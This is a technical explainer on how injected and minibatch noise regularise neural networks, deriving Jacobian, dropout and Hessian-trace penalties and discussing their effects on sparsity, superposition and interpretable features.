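# How training noise shapes the internal features of neural networks

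## Where noise enters training and what it could change

Training noise is randomness that enters a neural network's computations while it learns. In noise injection, engineers introduce this randomness on purpose by adding random numbers to the input, switching neurons off at random or jittering the weights. Noise also comes from the standard training method, which estimates each update from a small random sample of examples. By 1995 theorists knew that noise on the inputs acts like an extra term in the error function. *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) put that term into a form that a training algorithm could use directly.

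Most people who inject noise do so because it can improve a network's performance on data it has not seen, but it does not do so reliably. *Regularisation in neural networks* (Opperman, Bosman and Malan, 2026) compared nine techniques, including dropout and weight noise, on ten datasets, and in many cases the technique made performance worse.

Noise also changes what goes on inside the network. This matters to interpretability researchers, because it is easier to work out how a trained network reaches its outputs when its parts have separate, recognisable roles. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) reported in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that small networks trained on noisy images developed specialised neurons that stay off most of the time. They suggested noise as a way to make networks more interpretable.

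### A small network

The simplest network in that paper is enough to define the basic terms. Its input x is a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 3,072 numbers. It computes

z = W₁x + b₁

h = ReLU(z)

ŷ = W₂h + b₂

ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of h is one neuron's activation on x, and the matching entry of z is that neuron's pre-activation. Bricken and colleagues used 10,000 such neurons in a single hidden layer, called "hidden" because it sits between input and output. Training adjusts the weights, which are the entries of the matrices W₁ and W₂, and the biases b₁ and b₂, which shift the result up or down.

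The loss L measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Here it is the squared difference between the output ŷ and the target y, summed over the dataset. The target is the clean photograph, which the network has to reconstruct from a noisy copy. Gradient descent lowers the loss by small repeated steps, w ← w − η∇L(w), where w stands for all the weights and biases, the gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same update but computes the gradient from a random minibatch of examples.

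A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a left-facing curve. Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They lean towards the third but admit that it is slightly circular. They also treat features as directions in the space of activations. If a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) across two neurons and is present at strength 5, it adds 3 to the first neuron's activation and 4 to the second's. Considerable evidence supports this linear picture, but it remains a hypothesis.

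### Where noise enters, and in what form

| Place | What changes in the small network | Common example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | x becomes x + ε | Gaussian noise on pixels |
| Activations | h becomes h + ε, or each entry of h gets a random factor | Dropout, which sets each activation to zero with a fixed probability |
| Weights | W becomes W + ε for one step, or each weight gets a random factor | DropConnect, which zeroes individual weights at random |
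| Labels | y becomes y + ε | Random errors in the targets |
| Choice of minibatch | The gradient over all examples becomes the gradient over a random few | Ordinary SGD |

This list is not exhaustive. In *Rolling the dice for better deep learning performance* (2024), Altarabichi, Nowaczyk and colleagues tuned 22 randomness techniques together, including noise on the gradients, noise on the loss and random starting weights.

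"Noise on the activations" can also mean noise added either before or after the ReLU. If a neuron has a pre-activation of −5, noise added before the ReLU has no effect unless it exceeds 5, whereas noise added afterwards always changes the output. Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026), in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, measured a similar filtering effect in small digit classifiers that use an S-shaped sigmoid function instead of the ReLU. Noise reduced accuracy less when it was added before the sigmoid than after it. They added the noise to networks that were already trained, so the result describes how noise passes through a network but doesn't show what a network learns from it.

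Noise at any one place can differ in size, distribution and covariance. Its size is usually given as a variance σ². Its distribution can be Gaussian, all-or-nothing as in dropout, or heavy-tailed, with rare but very large values. The covariance describes whether the noise is equally strong in every direction (isotropic) and whether its components vary together.

The size of additive noise doesn't depend on the value it is added to, while multiplicative noise scales with the value. In *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) rewrite multiplicative noise on an activation as additive noise whose standard deviation is proportional to that activation. A neuron at 10 receives ten times as much noise as a neuron at 1, and a silent neuron receives none. Maksimov and colleagues applied noise after the sigmoid in a one-hidden-layer classifier. The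 strongest additive noise cut accuracy from about 94% to 31.6%, while multiplicative noise of the same nominal intensity cut it to 47.8%.

The noise level can stay constant or shrink during training. Practitioners call shrinking it annealing. *Simplicity Suffices for Parameter Noise Injection in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) compares weight noise with different covariances, some of which change from one pass through the data to the next. In *Effects of Noise on Convergence and Generalization in Recurrent Networks*, Jim, Horne and Giles studied networks that read sequences and also asked whether to draw fresh noise at every time step or once per sequence. Successive draws can be anticorrelated, so that each partly cancels the one before.

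With minibatch noise the engineer has much less choice. Its size depends on settings that people usually pick for other reasons. Altarabichi and colleagues give the approximation

g ≈ ηN / (B(1 − m))

for a small batch, where N is the number of training examples, B the batch size and m the momentum, which is the share of the previous update that carries over into the next. With 50,000 examples, batches of 100, a step size of 0.1 and no momentum, g is 50. Doubling the batch or halving the step brings it down to 25, so the usual practice of lowering the learning rate during training also anneals the noise. (A large step has effects of its own, such as overshooting, which the formula does not capture.) The shape of minibatch noise is largely out of the engineer's hands. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), it depends on the current weights and on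 the data, it is much stronger in some directions than in others, and it may have heavy tails.

These distinctions matter in practice. In *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, An (1996) added noise to the inputs, outputs, weights and weight changes of small networks. Input noise improved generalisation on both test problems, weight noise improved it on only one, and noise in the outputs or weight changes had almost no effect.

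### Explicit regularisers and implicit biases

Noise can steer training by two routes. One of them shows up in the loss once it has been averaged over the noise. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, define the explicit regulariser as the difference

R(w) = (average over the noise of the noisy loss at w) − (ordinary loss at w)

If a model has a single weight and computes wx, input noise of variance σ² adds exactly σ²w² to the average squared loss, so training with this noise penalises a large weight. Zero-mean label noise of the same variance adds only the constant σ², which has no gradient, so it has no explicit effect on the weight.

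An reached the same result for weak noise on the outputs and concluded that such noise cannot improve generalisation. That conclusion follows only if noise affects training solely through the averaged loss. But gradient descent uses one random draw at a time, and the resulting jitter can move the weights towards some solutions and away from others that have the same averaged loss. This second effect is an implicit bias. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes a penalty, which changes the objective, from step size, starting point and stopping time, which change the path through the space of weights. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Dynamics in Neural Networks with Exponential Spline Activations* (2026) points out that the two can lead to different solutions even on the same learning problem.

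Wei and colleagues separated the two routes by experiment. They trained LSTMs, a type of network that reads text one token at a time, on two standard language datasets with dropout. At each update they averaged the loss over k independent draws of the dropout noise. Raising k leaves the expected loss unchanged and divides the covariance of the dropout jitter by k. Performance on held-out text fell sharply as k grew, which should not have happened if only the explicit regulariser mattered. Adding random jitter of the right covariance to the gradients at k = 4 restored the performance of ordinary dropout. The explicit regulariser also had an effect, since even at k = 32 the model overfitted less than one trained without dropout.

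The jitter is not always useful. Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections*, made the same split for Gaussian noise on activations in dense and convolutional networks, and found that the implicit part made performance worse. The two papers use different noise, architectures and tasks, so each result may be right in its own setting. Theory does not yet help much in deciding between them because rigorous analysis of implicit effects is mostly confined to simple settings, according to *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026).

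Papers on training noise use "implicit" in incompatible ways. Bricken and colleagues say that noisy training introduces "three implicit loss terms", but they derive those terms by averaging over the noise, which makes them part of an explicit regulariser in Wei and colleagues' sense. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) likewise says that Gaussian weight noise "implicitly regularizes" by penalising the curvature of the loss. Wei and colleagues mention earlier authors who called the explicit term of dropout its "implicit bias".

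*Implicit regularization of dropout* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) describes two terms and calls both "implicit". One is part of the averaged loss and does not depend on the step size, while the other is proportional to the step size. This suggests a rough test for any claimed effect of injected noise, which is whether the effect persists at very small step sizes. Zhang and Xu tried this with a network that had a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. At a small step size, training with dropout and training with only the first term as a penalty gave similar test accuracy, above 88%, compared with 79% with neither.

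### What could change inside

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to only one feature, such as left-facing curves, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones, such as dog snouts and the colour red.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. For example, five features can share two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of a pentagon. The value read for one feature then includes some interference from the others, which does little harm when few features are present at once.

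Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, although people often treat them as proof of it. If two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each has its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the two features still occupy two dimensions at right angles. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the feature directions instead of the neurons.

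Such a rotation matters in some layers but not others. A layer has a privileged basis if something in the architecture or training treats the neurons' axes differently from other directions. The ReLU layer above has one because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. A word embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside a language model, has none because the next layer's weights can undo any rotation of it. Noise can also single out the neurons' axes. Dropout does this because it acts on each neuron separately, but isotropic Gaussian noise does not, because rotation leaves its distribution unchanged. Elhage and colleagues stress that features may not line up with neurons even when a layer has a privileged basis.

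Activation sparsity means that only a small share of a layer's neurons are active on any one input, for example 100 out of 10,000, with a different 100 for each photograph. The active share is also 1% if the same 100 neurons fire on every photograph and the other 9,900 are dead, meaning inactive on every input, but that layer is effectively a dense layer of 100 neurons. Bricken and colleagues stress this distinction and report no dead neurons in their noisily trained network.

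All these properties can vary between networks that do the same job. For example, adding an exact copy of any neuron in the small network and halving the outgoing weights of both leaves the output unchanged on every input. Both versions therefore fit the data equally well, but noise can favour one of them. If each activation receives independent noise of variance σ² after the ReLU, a single neuron with outgoing weight v passes noise of variance v²σ² to the output. The pair passes half that variance because their errors partly cancel, so the average squared loss is lower with the copy. Noise on the input would give both versions the same loss, since both copies would receive the same noise. Where noise does favour the copy, a person trying to interpret the network has to examine an extra neuron that provides no new information.

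Strong noise complicates the comparison because it can also worsen the network's fit to the clean data. In Bricken and colleagues' experiments, the reconstructions grew worse as the noise increased, and at standard deviations of about 0.8 and above, they kept only the general look of the image. A difference between two networks' neurons is easier to interpret when both networks do their task equally well. Among networks that fit the data equally well, which ones does training with a given noise tend to produce, and are their internal features easier to understand?

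## Noise on inputs and activations as a penalty on sensitivity

Training with weak noise on the inputs favours networks whose outputs change little when the input changes a little. A steep function turns a small disturbance of the input into a large error, so noise raises its average error more than it raises a flat function's. Christopher Bishop's *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* calculates the difference.

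### Expanding the error

Take a network with one output f(x), a target y and an error r = f(x) − y. Add noise ε to the input, with mean zero, variance σ² in every entry and no correlation between entries. If the noise is small, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the new output:

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + g·ε + ½ εᵀHε

Here g is the input gradient, which lists the derivative of the output with respect to each input, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Squaring the new error and dropping everything beyond second order in ε gives

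(r + g·ε + ½ εᵀHε)² ≈ r² + 2r g·ε + (g·ε)² + r εᵀHε

The next step is to average over the noise. The term 2r g·ε disappears because ε has mean zero. Multiplying out (g·ε)² produces products εᵢεⱼ, which average to zero when i and j differ and to σ² when they are the same. That term therefore becomes σ²‖g‖², where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared entries of g. By the same rule εᵀHε becomes σ² tr(H), where tr(H) is the sum of H's diagonal entries. This leaves

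average noisy loss ≈ r² + σ²‖g‖² + σ² r tr(H)

With several outputs, ‖g‖² becomes ‖J‖², the sum of all the squared entries of the Jacobian J, which is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. (Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ on the last term, which does not affect his conclusion.)

The middle term is the penalty on sensitivity. The last term is a problem because it can be negative. Where the network overshoots its target (r > 0), a function that curves sharply downwards lowers the total. An algorithm that minimised this expression directly could in principle lower it without limit by bending the function more and more.

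Bishop showed that the last term drops out at the minimum. Suppose the same input appears many times in the data, half the time with target 0 and half with target 2. The squared error is lowest when the output is the average target, 1. The individual errors are then +1 and −1, which cancel because each is multiplied by the same tr(H). Training with noise shifts the best output away from the average target by an amount of order σ². Since the last term already carries a factor of σ², it shrinks to order σ⁴, which the expansion ignores, and only the squared Jacobian remains.

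This argument holds only at the end of training, and only for a large dataset and a network flexible enough to reach the average target at every input. Away from the minimum the two penalties differ, so a network trained with noise and one trained with the Jacobian penalty may take different paths to the same function. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026), which adds artefact signals to brain recordings, gives two conditions under which the second-derivative term vanishes: either the network is locally linear in the directions of the noise, or the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs is close to zero. The second condition holds more closely as the network converges.

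### The linear case, where the result is exact

For a linear model f(x) = w·x there are no second derivatives, so the expansion has nothing to leave out. The noisy output is w·x + w·ε, and the average squared error rises by exactly the variance of w·ε:

penalty = σ²‖w‖²

With w = (3, 4) and σ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. The same formula holds for any σ and any noise distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Linear regression with this penalty is called ridge regression. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) confirms that the equivalence between input noise and this penalty is exact for linear regression.

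Because the penalty squares the weights, it is smaller when the weight is spread across inputs that carry the same information. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, and the model needs a total weight of 1 on that value. The weights (1, 0) give a penalty of σ². The weights (0.5, 0.5) give the same predictions on clean data with half the penalty, σ²(0.25 + 0.25). With ten identical inputs, the penalty is smallest when each weight is 0.1, which reduces it to σ²/10. Each input receives its own noise, so spreading the weight averages the noise, as with the copied neuron earlier.

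More generally, noise with covariance matrix Σ gives a linear model the penalty wᵀΣw, which penalizes sensitivity most in the directions where the noise is strongest. *Physiological Noise Augmentation* uses the nonlinear version, a Jacobian penalty weighted by the covariance of the artefacts, to make its speech decoder less sensitive to the artefacts.

*On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) extends the ridge result one step towards neural networks. It studies a model whose hidden layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the output weights. As the number of noisy copies of each example grows, training becomes equivalent to adding a weighted ridge penalty on the output weights and changing the activation function. The noise need not be small. In one simulation it was as strong as the inputs, and 180 copies per example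 came close to the predicted limit. The proof relies on an unproved conjecture, supported by the simulations, that certain nonlinear quantities behave like Gaussian ones. Because the hidden layer is not trained, the result cannot show how noise changes learned features.

### Noise in every layer

Camuto and colleagues, in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended Bishop's calculation to Gaussian noise on the input and on every hidden layer. Call the input layer 0 and the output layer L, and let layer k receive noise of variance σₖ². Their first theorem splits the explicit regulariser into a main term R and a remainder of higher-order and cross-layer effects:

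R = ½ × average over examples of Σₖ σₖ² tr(JₖᵀSJₖ)

The sum runs from k = 0 to L − 1. Jₖ is the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to layer k's activations, and S is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Jₖ determines how far noise in layer k moves the outputs, and S determines how much that movement raises the loss.

For the squared error, S is twice the identity matrix, so R is the average of Σₖ σₖ²‖Jₖ‖². Noise on the input alone gives Bishop's penalty again. For cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the network turns its raw outputs (logits) into class probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. The diagonal entries of S are qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), and those off the diagonal are −qᵢqⱼ. Camuto and colleagues keep only the diagonal:

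R ≈ ½ × average over examples of Σₖ σₖ² Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)‖Jₖ,ᵢ‖²

where Jₖ,ᵢ holds the derivatives of logit i. The factor qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99, so the penalty falls mostly on predictions that the network is unsure of. Bishop's own formula for cross-entropy divides by q(1 − q) instead of multiplying by it. The two agree, because he takes derivatives of the probabilities and Camuto and colleagues take derivatives of the logits.

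Dropping the off-diagonal entries can change the penalty. If noise shifts every logit by the same amount, the probabilities do not change and the true penalty is zero, but the diagonal formula still gives a positive penalty. Camuto and colleagues found that in small trained networks the diagonal entries of the relevant matrices dominated, though less clearly for the input layer.

#### Why the penalty weighs most on the last layers

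A chain of three linear neurons with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ shows how the penalty divides among layers. Noise on the input passes through all three weights, noise on the first hidden neuron through two, and noise on the second through only w₃. With equal variances and squared error,

R = σ²(w₁²w₂²w₃² + w₂²w₃² + w₃²)

The last weight, w₃, appears in all three terms, and the first, w₁, appears in only one. If all the weights are 1, the penalty is 3σ². Halving w₁ reduces it to 2.25σ², while halving w₃ reduces it to 0.75σ². The same holds in deep nonlinear networks, where the derivative of layer k with respect to the layer before it appears in k of the Jacobians.

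Doubling w₁ and halving w₃ leaves the chain's function unchanged but halves the penalty from 3σ² to 1.5σ², because the hidden activations become twice as large and noise of a fixed size disturbs them proportionally less. The same rescaling works in ReLU networks, since doubling a ReLU neuron's pre-activation doubles its output. Part of the penalty on hidden layers therefore depends on the scale of the activations rather than on what the network computes. Only the input term, ‖J₀‖², depends on the function alone.

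Camuto and colleagues looked for this layer-by-layer pattern in ReLU networks with six layers of 256 neurons. The size of the layer-to-layer derivatives fell steadily towards the output in networks trained with noise, but not in those trained without it.

#### The Fourier reading

A squared derivative is large for functions that oscillate quickly. The derivative of sin(ωx) is ω cos(ωx), whose square averages ω²/2, so multiplying a wave's frequency by ten at the same amplitude multiplies the penalty by a hundred. A second theorem by Camuto and colleagues extends this to general functions and weights the penalty by where the data lie. Together with the previous result, it implies that each layer of a noise-trained network should compute a smoother function than the layer before it.

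In one experiment, six-layer networks were trained to reproduce sums of sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. Networks with noise of variance 0.1 in each layer learned functions with less high-frequency content than networks without noise. The high frequencies were part of the target, so the noise suppressed real structure. The penalty applies to rapid variation whether it matters to the task or comes from overfitting.

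#### How much of the effect the penalty explains

R is useful only if the remainder is small. Camuto and colleagues measured both in untrained six-layer networks, using 250 random initialisations and noise variances of 0.1, 0.25, 1 and 4. They estimated the remainder by averaging the loss over 1,000 draws of the noise, then subtracting R and the ordinary loss. R was larger than the remainder in every case, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and on a dataset of Boston house prices. They also followed ten networks through their first 100 training steps, and R stayed larger throughout.

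Checking that R is larger than the remainder is a weak test, because a remainder nearly as big as R would also pass. Untrained networks also provide little evidence about features, which form later. A stronger test replaced the noise with R for a whole training run. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, convolutional and four-layer dense networks trained with R had almost the same test loss over time as networks trained with noise of variance 0.1. Both differed clearly from networks trained with neither. In a smaller network, the Hessian trace, which measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights change, also followed almost the same path under R as under noise.

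These experiments support the penalty as a description of weak Gaussian noise in small networks. But they compare losses and curvature, and two networks can match on both while their neurons respond to different things. None of the experiments compared the hidden neurons of a network trained with noise to those of a network trained with R.

Noise in every layer also reduced sensitivity to the input more than input noise alone did. Among two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, those trained with noise in every layer had entries of J₀ closest to zero. These networks also lost accuracy most slowly when Camuto and colleagues added noise to the test images. A smaller J₀ also changes the maps of input gradients that people use to explain predictions.

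### Dropout and other multiplicative noise

Larger activations don't reduce the relative effect of multiplicative noise such as dropout, because the noise grows with the activation. If p is the probability of dropping an activation, standard implementations of dropout multiply the remaining activations by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average unchanged.

Consider a linear readout ŷ = Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ, which computes an output from the activations hⱼ. Dropout multiplies each hⱼ by an independent random factor mⱼ:

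- mⱼ = 0 with probability p
- mⱼ = 1/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p

The factor has mean 1, and its square averages (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² = 1/(1 − p). Its variance is therefore 1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p). The neurons drop out independently, so their variances add up, and the average squared error rises by exactly

penalty = p/(1 − p) × Σⱼ wⱼ²hⱼ²

The factor multiplying the penalty is about 0.11 at p = 0.1, 1 at p = 0.5, and 9 at p = 0.9. A neuron with activation 10 and weight 0.1 has the same penalty as one with activation 1 and weight 1, so scaling up the activations and shrinking the weights to match does not reduce the penalty. Splitting the weight between duplicate neurons still does. If two neurons always have the same activation, their total penalty is half as large with weights (0.5, 0.5) as with (1, 0).

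Averaging the formula over a dataset gives a ridge penalty that weights each neuron by its mean squared activation. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) derives the same weighting for linear models with redundant parameters. In linear regression, rescaling every input feature to the same mean square makes this the ordinary ridge penalty.

In classification the penalty behaves less like ridge regression. Wager and colleagues derived an approximate penalty for logistic regression, the linear model for two classes:

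½ × p/(1 − p) × Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) xᵢⱼ² wⱼ²

Here i runs over the examples, j over the inputs, and qᵢ is the predicted probability for example i. A weight adds nothing to the penalty on examples where its input is zero, so a rarely active input can have a large weight with little penalty, provided that the model is confident when that input is active. Ridge regression penalizes the weight regardless of how often its input is active.

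Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 50 useful inputs, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless inputs that were always active. With 75 training examples, dropout reached 73% accuracy on test examples that contained a useful input, compared with 66% for a ridge penalty. Over all test examples, the gap narrowed to 55% against 53%, because most examples contained little or no signal. They add that dropout rewards rare, informative inputs only when they work together with other inputs to produce confident predictions.

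#### Does the formula account for dropout in deep networks?

Wei and colleagues derived the corresponding penalty for deep networks. It resembles the penalty of Camuto and colleagues, but uses p/(1 − p) times each neuron's squared activation instead of the fixed variance σₖ². Like Bishop, they dropped a term containing the network's own second derivatives. They trained LSTMs on Penn Treebank, which has about 900,000 tokens of text, with the penalty in place of dropout. The table gives the best perplexity on held-out text (lower is better).

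| Training method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Tuned ridge penalty | 112.04 |
| Jacobian penalty that weights all outputs equally | 108.76 |
| Derived penalty, with S | 84.52 |
| Dropout | 73.76 |
| Derived penalty plus derived gradient noise | 72.99 |

The penalty alone accounts for most of dropout's advantage over ridge regression. Adding the random jitter in the updates, the implicit effect that Wei and colleagues had already isolated, recovers the rest. In the second row, a plain penalty on the squared Jacobian barely helps in this setting. Most of the benefit depends on S, which concentrates the penalty on words whose predicted probability is near neither 0 nor 1.

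The jitter mattered less with more data. When Wei and colleagues trained Transformer-XL, an attention-based language model, on the roughly 103 million tokens of WikiText-103, averaging over several dropout draws per update no longer hurt performance. Perplexity was 29.45 without regularisation, 23.39 with dropout and 24.12 with the penalty alone. *Explicit Dropout* (2026) develops the same idea into a training method for transformers that replaces the random masks with a deterministic penalty.

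In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits with dropout and looked for the ridge penalty that best explained the final weights. The best fit explained only a small part of the remaining loss gradient, and retraining with that penalty instead of dropout did not reproduce the original test performance. These results agree with the formulas above, in which dropout's penalty depends on the activations and predictions as well as the weights.

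Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025) raise a more serious challenge in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, which studies dropout as a two-layer network becomes infinitely wide. As in the duplicate example, if n neurons each contribute about 1/n of the output, their dropout errors average out and the penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Chizat and colleagues proved that the penalty persists in the limit only if the learning rate also shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, which would make training impractically slow. The dropout rate must also be so extreme that only a handful of neurons stay active at each step. At ordinary learning rates, dropout instead becomes equivalent to computing the gradient with the full network and then updating only a random subset of neurons.

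They also trained a network with 4,000 hidden neurons to tell two handwritten digits apart. Masking neurons only when computing the updates performed almost as well as ordinary dropout. Adding an independent set of masks to the forward pass, which computes the output, either didn't help or made performance worse. The penalty still had an effect at this width, since ordinary dropout, which uses the same masks in both passes, did better than independent masks. This result seems to conflict with the Transformer-XL experiment, where the penalty recovered most of dropout's benefit. The theory covers two-layer networks in which each neuron's share of the output shrinks with width, and a deep transformer may not behave that way.

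In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) analysed dropout without the small-noise expansion. They derived equations that exactly describe training in two-layer networks with very many inputs, when each example appears only once. Without dropout, the hidden neurons trained on the same examples and picked up similar errors from noisy labels. Dropout made these errors less correlated, so more of them cancelled in the output. Each neuron matched the true pattern less closely, but the network as a whole predicted better. The best dropout rate rose with the amount of label noise, although too high a rate stopped the neurons from specialising.

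### Where the approximation fails

Dropout noise is seldom small, since it can remove an activation entirely. Consider a logistic model with one input that always equals 1, a weight w and dropout at p = 0.5. At w = 1 the exact penalty is 0.097 and the quadratic approximation gives 0.098. At w = 10 the exact penalty is 0.35, while the approximation gives 0.002. The approximation is proportional to q(1 − q), which is almost zero for a confident prediction, so it does not account for dropout removing the only evidence for that prediction half the time. Wager and colleagues observed a milder version of this error on a text classification task, where the approximation was accurate for most of training and became less accurate as predictions became very confident.

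In the same example, the exact penalty levels off at p × ln 2, about 0.35, as w grows, whereas a ridge penalty grows without limit. Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, showed that dropout's penalty in linear classification can remain bounded in this way and can even fall as a weight grows. They constructed data on which dropout provably suits the problem better than a ridge penalty, and other data on which the reverse holds.

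The expansion also assumes a smooth function, which a ReLU network is not. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025), a method that uses noise to make classifiers ignore misleading cues, notes that a ReLU classifier has zero second derivatives almost everywhere. It uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, to keep the curvature term active. But noise still shifts a ReLU's average output near the threshold where its slope changes. A ReLU neuron with a pre-activation of exactly 0 outputs 0 without noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1 before the ReLU, its average output is about 0.04, because the ReLU removes the negative half of the noise and keeps the positive half. This shift is proportional to σ. In a large dataset, the share of examples close enough to the threshold to show it is also proportional to σ, so the combined effect is of order σ², the same order as the Jacobian penalty. This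 effect exists even though the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, but Bishop's cancellation of errors can still remove it at the minimum.

A squared penalty also doesn't explain by itself why noisy training would produce sparse activations. Reducing a weight from 1 to 0.9 lowers the penalty by 0.19σ², while reducing it from 0.1 to 0 lowers it by only 0.01σ², so the pressure to shrink a weight weakens as it approaches zero. A ReLU network can lower its Jacobian by switching a neuron off, but it can get nearly the same reduction by shrinking the neuron's outgoing weights and leaving it active on every input. In the duplicate example, the penalty is even lower when more neurons represent the same feature. The sparse networks that Bricken and colleagues trained depend on the effects of noise large enough to carry neurons back and forth across the ReLU's threshold, which the expansion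 leaves out.

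## Noise on weights as a penalty on curvature, size and rank

Training with weight noise means adding fresh random numbers to the weights at each step, computing the gradient at the noisy weights, and applying that gradient to the original weights. On average this lowers a smoothed version of the loss, which is higher than the original wherever the loss curves sharply upwards. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues, 2023) shows that what this smoothing penalises depends on how the network combines its weights. The same Gaussian noise can have no effect, remove inputs from the model or lower the rank of a matrix.

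### The Hessian trace

Let w stand for all the weights and ε for a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance 1. For a small noise level σ,

L(w + σε) ≈ L(w) + σ g·ε + ½σ² εᵀHε

Here g and H contain the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Averaging works as it did for input noise. The term with g disappears, and εᵀHε becomes tr(H), the Hessian trace:

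average noisy loss ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2) tr(H)

*PRISM* (2026) applies the same argument to a language model, with noise on only some of its embedding vectors. The penalty then covers only the curvature along those vectors.

For the squared error L = (1/2n) Σᵢ rᵢ², where rᵢ is the prediction fᵢ minus the target yᵢ, the Hessian trace has two parts:

tr(H) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇fᵢ‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ tr(∇²fᵢ)

The first part measures how far the predictions move when the weights move. It corresponds to the squared Jacobian that input noise penalises, but with derivatives taken with respect to weights. The second part can be negative. Orvieto and colleagues drop it and work with an effective loss:

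effective loss = L + (σ²/2n) Σᵢ ‖∇fᵢ‖²

They give two conditions, either of which justifies this step. One is that tr(∇²fᵢ) is zero at every setting of the weights. This holds if the prediction is linear in each weight when the others stay fixed, as in the product w₂w₁x. ReLU networks also satisfy it if the noise is too weak to push a neuron across its threshold. In a large dataset some examples will lie close to a threshold, so the earlier caveat about ReLU and input noise applies here too.

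The other condition is that the network can fit every target exactly. The errors rᵢ at the minimum are then at most of order σ, which reduces the dropped term from order σ² to order σ³. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) includes the extreme case, a transformer whose weights reproduce the target function perfectly, so its loss Hessian contains only products of first derivatives. Once noise moves the weights, the errors are no longer zero and the second derivatives contribute again.

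### How the architecture changes the penalty

In an ordinary linear model f = wx, the derivative of the prediction with respect to w is x. The penalty is σ²/2 times the average of x², which does not depend on w. Weight noise therefore has no explicit effect on linear regression, whereas input noise gives a ridge penalty.

#### The Lasso from a difference of squares

A diagonal network computes the same linear function but writes each coefficient as β = w₁² − w₂². Take a single example with x = 1 and target y. Noise on both weights changes the prediction from β to

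β + 2σ(w₁ε₁ − w₂ε₂) + σ²(ε₁² − ε₂²)

The average is still β, because ε₁² and ε₂² both average 1. The variance is 4σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + 4σ⁴. With the loss ½(y − β)², the noise adds half of this variance:

average noisy loss = ½(y − β)² + 2σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + 2σ⁴

This result is exact at any noise level. Orvieto and colleagues derive the penalty from their second condition, but the model also meets the first, since the second derivatives of w₁² and −w₂² are 2 and −2.

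Many pairs of weights give the same β. For example, β = 1 results from w₁² = 1 and w₂² = 0, but also from w₁² = 3 and w₂² = 2. The first pair has a penalty of 2σ² and the second has 10σ². In general the penalty is lowest when one of the two weights is zero, and w₁² + w₂² then equals |β|. Leaving out the constant, training minimises

½(y − β)² + 2σ²|β|

Statisticians call this the Lasso. For positive β, the derivative is β − y + 2σ², so the minimum is at β = y − 2σ² if y is larger than 2σ². If y lies between −2σ² and 2σ², the minimum is at exactly zero. With σ = 0.5, a target of 2 gives β = 1.5, and a target of 0.4 gives β = 0. A ridge penalty of ¼β² would give 1.33 and 0.27, so it would shrink the small coefficient without setting it to zero.

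The penalty is quadratic in the weights but proportional to the size of β. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0 lowers the penalty by 0.2σ², as much as reducing β from 1 to 0.9. Unlike a squared penalty on β, it pushes β toward zero just as strongly when β is small.

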